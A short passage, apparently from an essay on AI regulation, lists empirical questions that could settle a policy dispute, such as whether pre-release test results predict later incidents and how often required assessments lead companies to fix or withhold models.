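The two sides disagree partly about questions that data could answer. One is whether test results before release predict incidents afterwards. If models with bad scores caused no more incidents than models with good ones, early rules would require the wrong tests. Another is how quickly a test goes out of date, since a statute shouldn't name a test that is useless within a year. A third is how many products companies delay or abandon because of an assessment, and how many of those companies are small.

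The most useful fact would be how often a required assessment makes a company fix or withhold a model. Officials in China and at the EU's AI Office must already know of some cases, but neither group publishes them.
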